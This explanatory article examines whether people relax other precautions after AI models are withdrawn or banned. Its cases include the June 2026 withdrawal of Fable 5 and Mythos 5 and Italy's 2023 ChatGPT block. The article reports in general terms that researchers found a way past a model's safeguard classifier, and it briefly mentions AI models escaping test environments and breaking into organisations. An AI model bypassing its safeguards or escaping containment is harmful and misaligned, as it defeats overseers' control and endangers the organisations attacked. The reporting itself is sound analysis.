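# Risk compensation after AI model withdrawals and bans

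## What does it mean to withdraw or ban an AI model, and what might be relaxed afterwards?

Risk compensation means taking more risk, or fewer precautions, because one feels better protected. Researchers have argued over it for about fifty years, mostly in connection with cars, where a driver who buckles a seat belt may then drive faster. An artificial intelligence (AI) model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. When a company or a government takes a dangerous model out of use, people may feel safer and relax other precautions. There is almost no direct evidence on whether they do, so most claims about it rely on evidence from older hazards.

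### Kinds of withdrawal and ban

A withdrawal takes a released model out of use, by its developer's choice or under a government order. A ban is a rule forbidding the supply or use of a model, for everyone or for a group such as government staff. In practice there are five kinds of case:

- A developer withdraws its own model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began removing it three days later, because it flattered users and fed their anger and doubts, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.
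- A government orders a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their developer shut both off for every customer in order to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- A country blocks a product. Indonesia restricted access to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026 over fake pornographic images, and Malaysia followed a day later, Fortune (2026) reported.
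- A government or an employer forbids its own staff to use a product. On 4 February 2025 the Australian Government directed its agencies to prevent the use or installation of anything from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.
- A law bans one kind of application, whichever model runs it. The EU's prohibition on "nudification", the making of sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

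Withdrawals and bans vary widely in how much hazard they remove. Australia's direction left DeepSeek available to everyone outside government. Google took its Gemma model off AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after a US senator accused it of inventing a sexual misconduct allegation. Digital Watch's *Google removes Gemma AI model following defamation claims* reports that developers could still reach the model through a programming interface. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall those copies. The risk that remains after a withdrawal or ban is called the residual risk, and it is rarely zero.

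A decision never to release a model falls outside these definitions. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The public had never had access to the model, so people had no precautions specific to it that they could relax.

### A hospital in the week after

Picture a hospital whose small security team has had a bad spring. A new AI model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software, and attackers can use it as easily as anyone. The team has therefore started installing urgent security fixes within two days, where it used to do so once a month, and has put someone on the night shift to watch the network logs. Then the model goes offline, and it is the following Monday. (The hospital is invented, and so are its numbers below.)

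If the team returns to monthly patching because it thinks attackers have lost their best tool, that is risk compensation. James Hedlund, who reviewed the injury research in 2000, explained that under this theory we "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. This need not be a mistake, since ending the night shift may be a sensible way to spend a small budget if the danger really has dropped.

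Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The team would show moral hazard if it relaxed after the hospital bought insurance against cyberattacks, even if it thought an attack was as likely as before. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article on search engines that could spot signs of illness in people's queries, treats moral hazard and risk compensation as one idea. Its example is a user who doesn't see a doctor because they assume the search engine will warn them if they are ill. That user bears the harm personally, so risk compensation is the better name.

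Crowding out happens when one party does less protective work because another does more. The hospital might stop testing its suppliers' AI tools because the government now seems to vet models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a version of this mathematically. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a general-purpose developer chooses how safe and capable to make its model, and a specialist firm adapts that model for a particular use. The two companies bargain beforehand over how to split the revenue. If the rules apply only to the specialist, the developer can leave the safety work to it. The lead researcher, Benjamin Laufer, calls this free-riding in PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, which gives cuts to outside safety audits as an example. In the mathematical model, suitable standards for both companies remove the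 problem and make both safety and performance higher than with no regulation. Nobody has yet shown real developers behaving this way after a ban.

Substitution means moving to another model or product that does the same thing. When attackers switch to a rival model, they reduce the benefit of the withdrawal, but they don't make the hospital any less careful. In June 2026, 54 security professionals made this complaint to US officials, writing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, among others, could already find insecure code (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

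False reassurance is the belief that risk has fallen by more than it has. It can exist without any change in behaviour. The team might think it is far safer than it is but keep patching every two days because an auditor insists. A team can also relax its precautions a little without false reassurance, having judged the residual risk accurately.

Two other terms in the older literature are easily confused with risk compensation. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, distinguishes it from disinhibition, in which a person stops restraining themselves and no longer cares about the risk, as a drunk person might. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes it from risk homeostasis, the stronger claim that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever it changes. The hospital could relax somewhat without trying to restore a preferred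 level of risk.

### The chain that has to hold

For the worry to be right about this hospital, five things must all be true:

1. The team notices the withdrawal.
2. It believes that its own risk has fallen.
3. It has something to gain by relaxing.
4. It is free to relax.
5. The protection it gives up is worth more than the protection the withdrawal gave.

Hedlund's review concluded that people compensate for safety measures in some settings and not in others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises the review's four deciding factors: how visible the measure is, what effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

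At the hospital, the third link looks strong because fast patching requires overtime and every fix may put a scanner out of service for an hour. The fourth looks weaker because an insurer or regulator may set the patching schedule. The second is the hardest to guess, because the team would have to believe that this particular model accounted for much of the danger the hospital faced and that attackers have nothing comparable to turn to.

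The fifth link requires changed behaviour to add more risk than the withdrawal removes. Offset is the share of a measure's expected safety gain that is lost to changed behaviour. Suppose the hospital faced a 10 percent chance of a serious breach this year, and the withdrawal alone would lower that to 8 percent. If slower patching adds back one percentage point, the offset is 50 percent and the risk is 9 percent, still lower than before the withdrawal. If it adds back two points, the offset is complete and the risk returns to 10 percent. If it adds three, the risk rises to 11 percent, and only this case satisfies the fifth link. A partial offset makes a withdrawal less useful than promised, which is a less serious problem.

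If attackers switch to a rival model, the withdrawal alone might lower the hospital's risk only to 9.8 percent, and the same one-point increase from slower patching would then bring it to 10.8 percent. Prompt patching works against every attacker, with or without AI, while the withdrawal removes only one tool, so a team that patches more slowly because of the withdrawal can easily end up at greater risk than before.

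A rival prediction, the warning effect, is that people read a ban as a sign of danger and become more careful. Official wording often encourages that reading. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* on DeepSeek tells staff in that Australian state that the federal government found the products to pose "an unacceptable level of security risk". A hospital team might reason that if a government will pull a commercial product over software flaws, the hospital should address its own flaws sooner. The same hospital can show both responses, cancelling the night shift while speeding up patching. Across many hospitals, the two responses could cancel out, so an average change of zero wouldn't show that nobody had reacted.

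### Why a ban is unlike a seat belt

Most of the classic research on risk compensation concerns protective devices, which work differently from bans. A seat belt protects the driver, who feels it on every trip and also controls the accelerator. A ban removes one hazard from everyone's surroundings without changing anyone's equipment.

Road engineers distinguish between removing a hazard and protecting people from it. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) reproduces the options in a 1993 roadside safety manual, in order of preference: removing the hazard, moving it further from the road, making it less harmful to hit, and shielding it with a barrier. Withdrawing a model corresponds to the first option. It is like felling one tree beside a wooded road. A driver might speed up afterwards, but only if they had been driving slowly because of that tree and forgot about the others.

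This suggests a weaker effect than a seat belt's, since nobody feels the absence of a model while deciding whether to install a patch. But unlike a seat belt, a ban comes with a week of headlines, which could strengthen the effect. The face-mask study is a closer match in one respect, because it tests whether people stand nearer to someone else who is wearing a mask. As with a ban, one party takes the precaution and another may relax.

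Unlike a seat belt, a withdrawal can also remove protection directly. The security professionals' main objection in June was that defenders had lost a good tool. If the hospital had been using the model to check its own software, its defences weakened as soon as the model went offline, before anyone on the team felt safer. Anyone measuring risk compensation has to separate that loss from the effects of people taking less care.

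### The other defences

After a ban, people might relax their other defences, the precautions that remain useful whichever model is available. For companies and other organisations such as the hospital, these are mostly routines such as patching software, monitoring networks, having staff check what an AI tool produces, and limiting what they may paste into it. A ban can refer people back to these routines. When Western Australia's government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek, the same direction said that its position did not extend to other AI products and referred agencies to the state's general AI policy for those (WA Government, 2025).

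Developers still need their own defences on the models that stay on sale. Anthropic said in its June statement that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. It therefore relied on several layers of defence: the safeguards, thousands of hours of internal and external testing, monitoring to catch and shut down attacks, and keeping customer data for 30 days so that staff could study the jailbreaks that got through. After withdrawing a model, a developer could persuade itself that the danger lay in that model and weaken these defences on its others.

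For legislators, the defences that might be relaxed are laws not yet passed and rules not yet enforced, such as testing requirements, incident reporting and money for inspectors. A prominent ban might reduce the pressure for all of them, but it need not. The EU's nudification ban took effect on the same day that a grace period ended for older generative AI systems, whose providers must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The fines are up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

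Members of the public can protect themselves by doubting a shocking picture until they know where it came from, keeping private photographs off public accounts, and checking a chatbot's medical advice with someone qualified. An Indonesian who heard in January that Grok was blocked could still come across a deepfake made with another tool.

### Who raises the worry, and who distrusts it

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has made the argument about AI rules in general. Its commentary *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) draws an analogy with nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. It argues that the flag gave the public a "false sense of security" because people had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars, and lacked the skill when the rules were relaxed. The commentary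 suggests that European and American AI rules may have the same effect, but gives no data to support the analogy. Its mechanism also differs slightly from the hospital's, since the pedestrians never developed a precaution, whereas the security team would be dropping one it already had.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, object that AI regulation assumes tests can establish a model's safety the way crash tests do for a car. If they are right, a pass mark could reassure people more than it should. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, compares some AI safety measures to a climber's chalk, which helps the climber get higher and so makes the eventual fall worse. That comparison fits measures that let AI development continue. A withdrawal removes one model, so it creates this problem only if others take more risks with the remaining models as a result.

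Critics distrust risk compensation arguments because opponents of earlier safety rules, including those for cars, used them too. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of federal vehicle standards by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance* says this result has since been proven wrong. The idea still spread, and according to Slate's *the insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger*, it helped motorcycle associations campaign against compulsory helmets when California was the only state without a helmet law. Critics of the theory have also made mistakes. In *Correction*, Pless (2016) had to apologise for inaccurate quotations in an earlier attack on it, *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted*.

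A related suspicion is that talk about users' behaviour excuses manufacturers from responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's criticism of carmakers to AI, describes the motor industry's old slogan, "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", as a way of drawing attention away from vehicle design. But the paper also accepts that seat belts can lead to riskier driving. One can believe that people sometimes compensate in this way and still object when a company uses that as a reason not to change its product.

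## Did organisations lower their defences when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn?

Nobody knows whether organisations lowered their defences. No published study compares defences before, during and after the withdrawal of June 2026, and the existing figures on patching, security budgets and insurance come from surveys with other purposes. The episode is well documented, and some of the evidence on how much danger the withdrawal removed is good. Neither gives much reason to suspect a large drop in vigilance, but a small or short one could easily have gone unnoticed.

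### Three days on sale, nineteen days off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives vetted organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before launch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

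Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

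The two sides describe that Friday differently. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

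Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, and few organisations can have built precautions around it in that time. Since April, when Anthropic announced an earlier model called Mythos Preview, security teams had been told to prepare for AI-assisted hacking in general. In May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates, Computer Weekly reported. A team that relaxed in June would have had to assume that the withdrawal of two models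 had ended this much wider threat.

### How much danger went away

Anthropic's tests suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little capability. The company checked whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Many of them, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit it. All eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest model in its range. All of these models remained available while Fable 5 was withdrawn. However, the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so they do not show what else Fable 5 might have done if misused.

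Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, which makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". But criminals couldn't sign up for it. SC Media puts Project Glasswing's membership at about 200, all vetted. Unless somebody had stolen access or could reach the same abilities through Fable 5, withdrawing Mythos 5 took it away only from defenders.

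Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried that an organisation had gained access to Mythos and that China might use such access to copy the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). If officials were right about either the workaround or the access to Mythos, the withdrawal removed a serious danger, and it was defensible to cut access first and argue afterwards.

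The public evidence about the workaround tends to support Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic or its allies. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who campaigned for the models' return, said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon did not claim to have done this with Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that they concerned defensive work. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the repair. The officials who say otherwise spoke anonymously, and the accounts of Kessler's testimony contain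 no test results. There is too little public evidence on Chinese access to judge.

In *Mythos*, an article for the security training body SANS, O'Connor and Roccia cite ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Mythos succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120, so an attacker who switched from Mythos to GPT-5.5 would succeed about three quarters as often. O'Connor and Roccia think even this gap overstates Mythos's advantage, because the software built around a model matters more than the model. They point to researchers who used a mid-range open-weight model with purpose-built tools to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome.

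Open-weight models limit what any withdrawal can achieve, because nobody can switch them off. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If the gap was about the same in June, a permanent withdrawal would have kept the abilities of Mythos 5 from people who rely on open-weight models until around the new year. The actual withdrawal lasted roughly a tenth as long.

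For most organisations, the June withdrawal looks more like the version of the hospital example in which attackers switch to a rival model and the risk barely falls. It would have helped an organisation more if a foreign state was targeting it with stolen access to Mythos, if any such access existed.

### What security teams were hearing

Official advice gave organisations no reason to lower their defences. On 10 June, two days before the order, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a binding directive requiring federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly. It warned that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. In its announcement, quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026), the agency said AI was also "vastly increasing" the pace at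 which people discover flaws. The shutdown did not suspend the directive.

Advice issued while the models were offline was just as urgent. NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026), published by New Zealand's cyber security centre on 18 June, told organisations to patch often and to assume that attackers will get in. Four days later, the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that advanced AI would transform hacking within months. They urged organisations to speed up patching, restrict access to important systems and rehearse for incidents. Neither document mentions the withdrawal.

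People who followed the official advice had little reason to believe that their own risk had fallen, which is the second step in risk compensation. We can infer less from the advice about a hospital manager who saw a headline about a dangerous AI going offline and never opened an advisory.

The CISA directive also makes federal patching records harder to interpret, because it tells agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and defer minor ones. If agencies turn out to have fixed minor flaws more slowly after mid-June, they may have been following the directive rather than lowering their defences.

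Security executives sounded no calmer than the officials. On the day of the order, *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch* (Alger, 2026) collected comments on the new model. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace advised defenders to assume that attackers would eventually use any useful capability. Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint, which sells data-management software, told companies not to "outsource your security to the AI provider". After the shutdown, Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or something almost as powerful.

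All these people work for companies that sell security products and benefit when customers are worried. Their comments show what the industry was telling its customers, but not whether the customers listened. Journalists would not have thought to interview the people most likely to have lowered their defences.

There is only one piece of evidence for the warning effect, and it is weak. William Wright, who runs the firm Closed Door Security, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that the American reaction "suggests that the worries around jailbreaking these models are real". He took the order as a sign of danger, as the warning effect predicts, but he also thought it was the wrong response and would create chaos among the firms that had come to depend on the models.

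### The open letter

The most visible reaction came from people who wanted the models back. Stamos organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, which gained signatures so quickly that reports differ on the total. Axios counted over 40 on the evening of Sunday 14 June, and Infosecurity Magazine gives 54 for the same day. O'Connor and Roccia mention 76 "within days", and IAPP nearly 80. SC Media reported 126 early the next week, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios reported nearly 150 on Tuesday 16 June.

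The loss of defensive tools, which the letter complains about, is a different harm from complacency and ends sooner. A team gets its scanner back on the day the model returns, but a team that cancelled its night shift out of complacency may take longer to restore it.

Defenders probably lost less than the letter implies. The Glasswing members lost a powerful tool for two weeks or more, but other defenders had only ever had Fable 5, whose safeguards limited security work by design. O'Connor and Roccia found that even trivial security questions made it switch to a weaker model. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, pointed out to the letter's supporters that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, and said that some of the letter's statements contradict each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities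 that they had earlier presented as a threat. SC Media reports both criticisms.

The letter is indirect evidence about complacency. Its signatories argued that rival models could do the same work and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. People who believe that have no reason to think an attack has become less likely, so at least 150 or so of the best-informed defenders seem not to have been falsely reassured. But they chose to sign, and there was no equivalent letter for security managers who felt relieved, so the signatories may not be typical.

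### Patching, budgets and insurance

Organisations were patching slowly long before June. CyberScoop reports figures from an annual study of more than 13,000 organisations by Verizon, the telecoms company. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in the 2026 edition, up from 32 a year earlier. In 2025, the organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent the year before.

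In October the credit-rating company Moody's put the median time to fix a known exploited flaw at 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). That is about twice Verizon's 43 days, but it doesn't show that patching times doubled after the withdrawal, because the two companies studied different organisations and different sets of flaws. Verizon's own figures also show that patching was already getting worse before either model existed.

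Other surveys from the autumn have similar limits:

- Data on 1,293 firms from the security company Detectify showed that between 86 and 97 percent of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, as Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reported at the end of September. That backlog would include anything that teams neglected in June, along with everything they had neglected for other reasons, possibly for years.
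- In a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45 percent of the IT service providers surveyed took over three months to patch critical systems, according to Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*.
- Microsoft found that fewer than half of a sample of company devices had installed an update two weeks after its release, according to WindowsForum (2026), in *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk*.

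All of these figures describe how slow organisations are. A lull would mean that the same organisations were slower between 12 June and 1 July than they would otherwise have been, and none of the published figures isolates those weeks. The shutdown was also short compared with the median delay of 43 days, so a typical flaw that came to light during it would have gone unfixed until after the models returned, even if organisations had not slowed down.

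A short lull could still have done damage. In the third quarter of 2026, 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). A two-week lull would leave an organisation that normally patches within two days, like the invented hospital, exposed during the most dangerous period, but would make much less difference to one that normally takes six weeks.

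Workload also makes patching times harder to interpret. Rapid7 counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter. With that many to fix, a team's average patching time could rise even if the team worked harder and was just as careful as before.

Security budgets offer even less evidence. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March, three months before the withdrawal, so its results can't show whether organisations relaxed afterwards. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), published in August, reports that spending was growing by 11 to 12 percent a year. More than 80 percent of the security chiefs expected to keep increasing their budgets into 2027, and nobody has reported surveying them again. The *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by the research firm ISG found a smaller rise of 5 percent for 2026, and 58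 percent of its respondents called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. Companies mostly set these budgets once a year. Staff hours, overtime and postponed maintenance would change sooner, but the surveys don't cover them.

Insurers could reveal a lull by charging less because they thought the danger had fallen, or by finding that their clients had become careless. Prices were falling, but they had started falling before June, so the drop isn't evidence that the withdrawal reassured anyone. S&P Global described insurers offering more cover for less money while still declining risks they thought underpriced. Its *Soft Market, Hard Reality* adds that they were tightening terms for some badly performing clients.

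Insurers' demands may have made it harder for organisations to lower their defences. Airmic, the British association of risk and insurance managers, saw insurers paying more attention to how quickly clients detect and fix flaws, and thought that tools such as Mythos would strengthen the trend. It saw no clear sign that insurers were adding exclusions for AI. A client who expects questions about patching speed at the next renewal has a reason to keep patching even after a model is withdrawn.

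### The rush to patch later in the year

By autumn many organisations were working harder on their defences. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. When a string of technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency that month, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that hasty patching can itself cause faults. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on hasty patching.

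Five months after the withdrawal, organisations were patching so fast that they broke their own systems. They would not have done so if the withdrawal had persuaded them that AI-assisted hacking was no longer their problem. This is evidence against a lasting drop in defences, but only weak evidence against a temporary one.

The count of recorded vulnerabilities measures how many flaws researchers and software makers find and report. Whether hospitals patch those flaws doesn't affect the count, so it could double even if every hospital fell behind on patching.

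The racing is better evidence because it concerns what organisations actually did, but it came long after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had returned. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for stronger cyber defences in August and warned of "a limited window" in which to build them. This was after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into several organisations. Teams that had relaxed their defences in June would therefore have had good reason to catch up.

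An organisation that did more security work after the withdrawal may still have done less than it would have otherwise. Suppose a hospital fixed 40 flaws in May and 60 in July. If the surge in new flaws would have led it to fix 70 without the withdrawal, then the withdrawal reduced its fixes by ten, but its records wouldn't show this. Similarly, the slow patching in the surveys doesn't rule out a warning effect, because a hospital that fell behind in June might have fallen further behind if the order hadn't frightened it.

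### Safeguards, testing and new rules

Anthropic tightened its safeguards before Fable 5 came back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests for help with ordinary programming. It opened a scheme for outside researchers to report ways around the safeguards, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help with the testing. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed further commitments, including reporting malicious activity to the government and helping to write standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

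Anthropic does not appear to have relaxed its safeguards, but it wanted its models back and had to satisfy the government to get them. A developer that has permanently given up on a model has no such incentive, so the June episode doesn't show whether it would neglect the safeguards on the models it still sells. Anthropic has reported no loosening of safeguards on its other models. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic compared them.

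Anthropic has also started drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version proposed in Anthropic's announcement scores four things: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. A scale like this might prevent a future withdrawal that removes little risk. But developers would be helping to write the standard by which governments judge them, which is a reason to involve people other than developers in writing it.

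Axios reported worries that developers, afraid of punishment, would remove abilities that defenders use to find and fix flaws. Moussouris argued that no repair could remove the behaviour described in Amazon's report without making the model less useful for defence. The extra refusals from Anthropic's new classifier fit that argument, though the company says it will keep working to reduce them. Here too, the possible harm comes from a less useful model, not from anyone taking less care.

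By the end of June, the government had more testing of new models, at least on paper, and a stronger threat to use against companies. Kessler told the House committee on 17 July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. He expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A legislator could conclude from this that no statute is needed, because the government has shown that it can switch off a dangerous model with a letter.

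The order seems to have made the three committee members whom S&P Global quoted more interested in how the government handles such cases. Ami Bera, a Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected to making policy by private letter and wanted rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, for which the bureau was requesting $301 million, up from $122 million. One hearing is weak evidence about Congress as a whole.

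Elsewhere in government, some defences were weakening for reasons unrelated to the withdrawal. Axios reported on 16 June that several officials had left the administration in recent weeks, raising doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remained, and that the administration had sidelined the country's main cyber agency. Anyone who finds that federal cyber defences got worse in the summer of 2026 would need to account for these changes before blaming the withdrawal.

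## Did the public become less careful after consumer AI bans?

Researchers and app-tracking firms have counted which products people used after consumer AI bans, but nobody has measured how careful those people were. Download figures and search data don't show what people will type into the remaining chatbots after a regulator blocks one over privacy. They also don't show whether people keep their photographs private and doubt the pictures they see once a government has blocked an image generator over fake nudes.

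### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a block on ChatGPT starting the next day. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The Garante lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI agreed to give users more information and rights, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had also added an age check, IAPP noted.

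The block was sudden and applied only in Italy, which gave economists a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 of them were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. If the Italians' output changed after the block and their neighbours' did not, the block was the likely cause.

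In the first two working days after the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a release, a version of a program that others can install. Only about one user in 40 published a release on a given day, so this was a drop of 1.2 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be anything from about a tenth to nine tenths. Total activity did not change, users with no listed organisation showed no effect, and no difference was detectable from the third working day.

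A larger study has since replaced this one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall change in the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested edits. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests). The less experienced programmers may have done better because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

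Accepted edits are the closest measure of care in either paper. Programmers who had become careless would probably have had more edits rejected, and the opposite happened. But code can improve because programmers have lost an error-prone tool, even if they take no more care. And because the block was about privacy, it gave nobody a reason to think their code was safer.

Both papers also looked at how Italians got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the block. On Monday 3 April, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's relative scale of search interest, which does not measure the share of people searching. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry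 points to an anonymity network that are hard for firewalls to detect, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky moved these results to an appendix and called them tentative. They had no daily figures for actual VPN use, and many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so people may have bypassed the block mainly at home.

Circumvention differs from risk compensation, in which people take less care because they feel safer. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT wanted the product back and gave up whatever protection the block offered. Risk compensation would look more like an accountant switching to another AI tool and pasting in clients' tax returns, on the assumption that the regulator had already dealt with the tool that leaked data. Blocking VPNs might reduce circumvention, but it would not make the accountant more careful,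 and the GitHub, search and Tor data would not capture the accountant's behavior.

As a condition of lifting the block, the Italian regulator, the Garante (2023), required OpenAI to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web by 15 May, telling people how the company used their personal data to train its models. If the campaign worked, some Italians may have become more careful than they were before the block, but there seems to be no survey comparing what they typed into chatbots before and after it.

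### DeepSeek in South Korea

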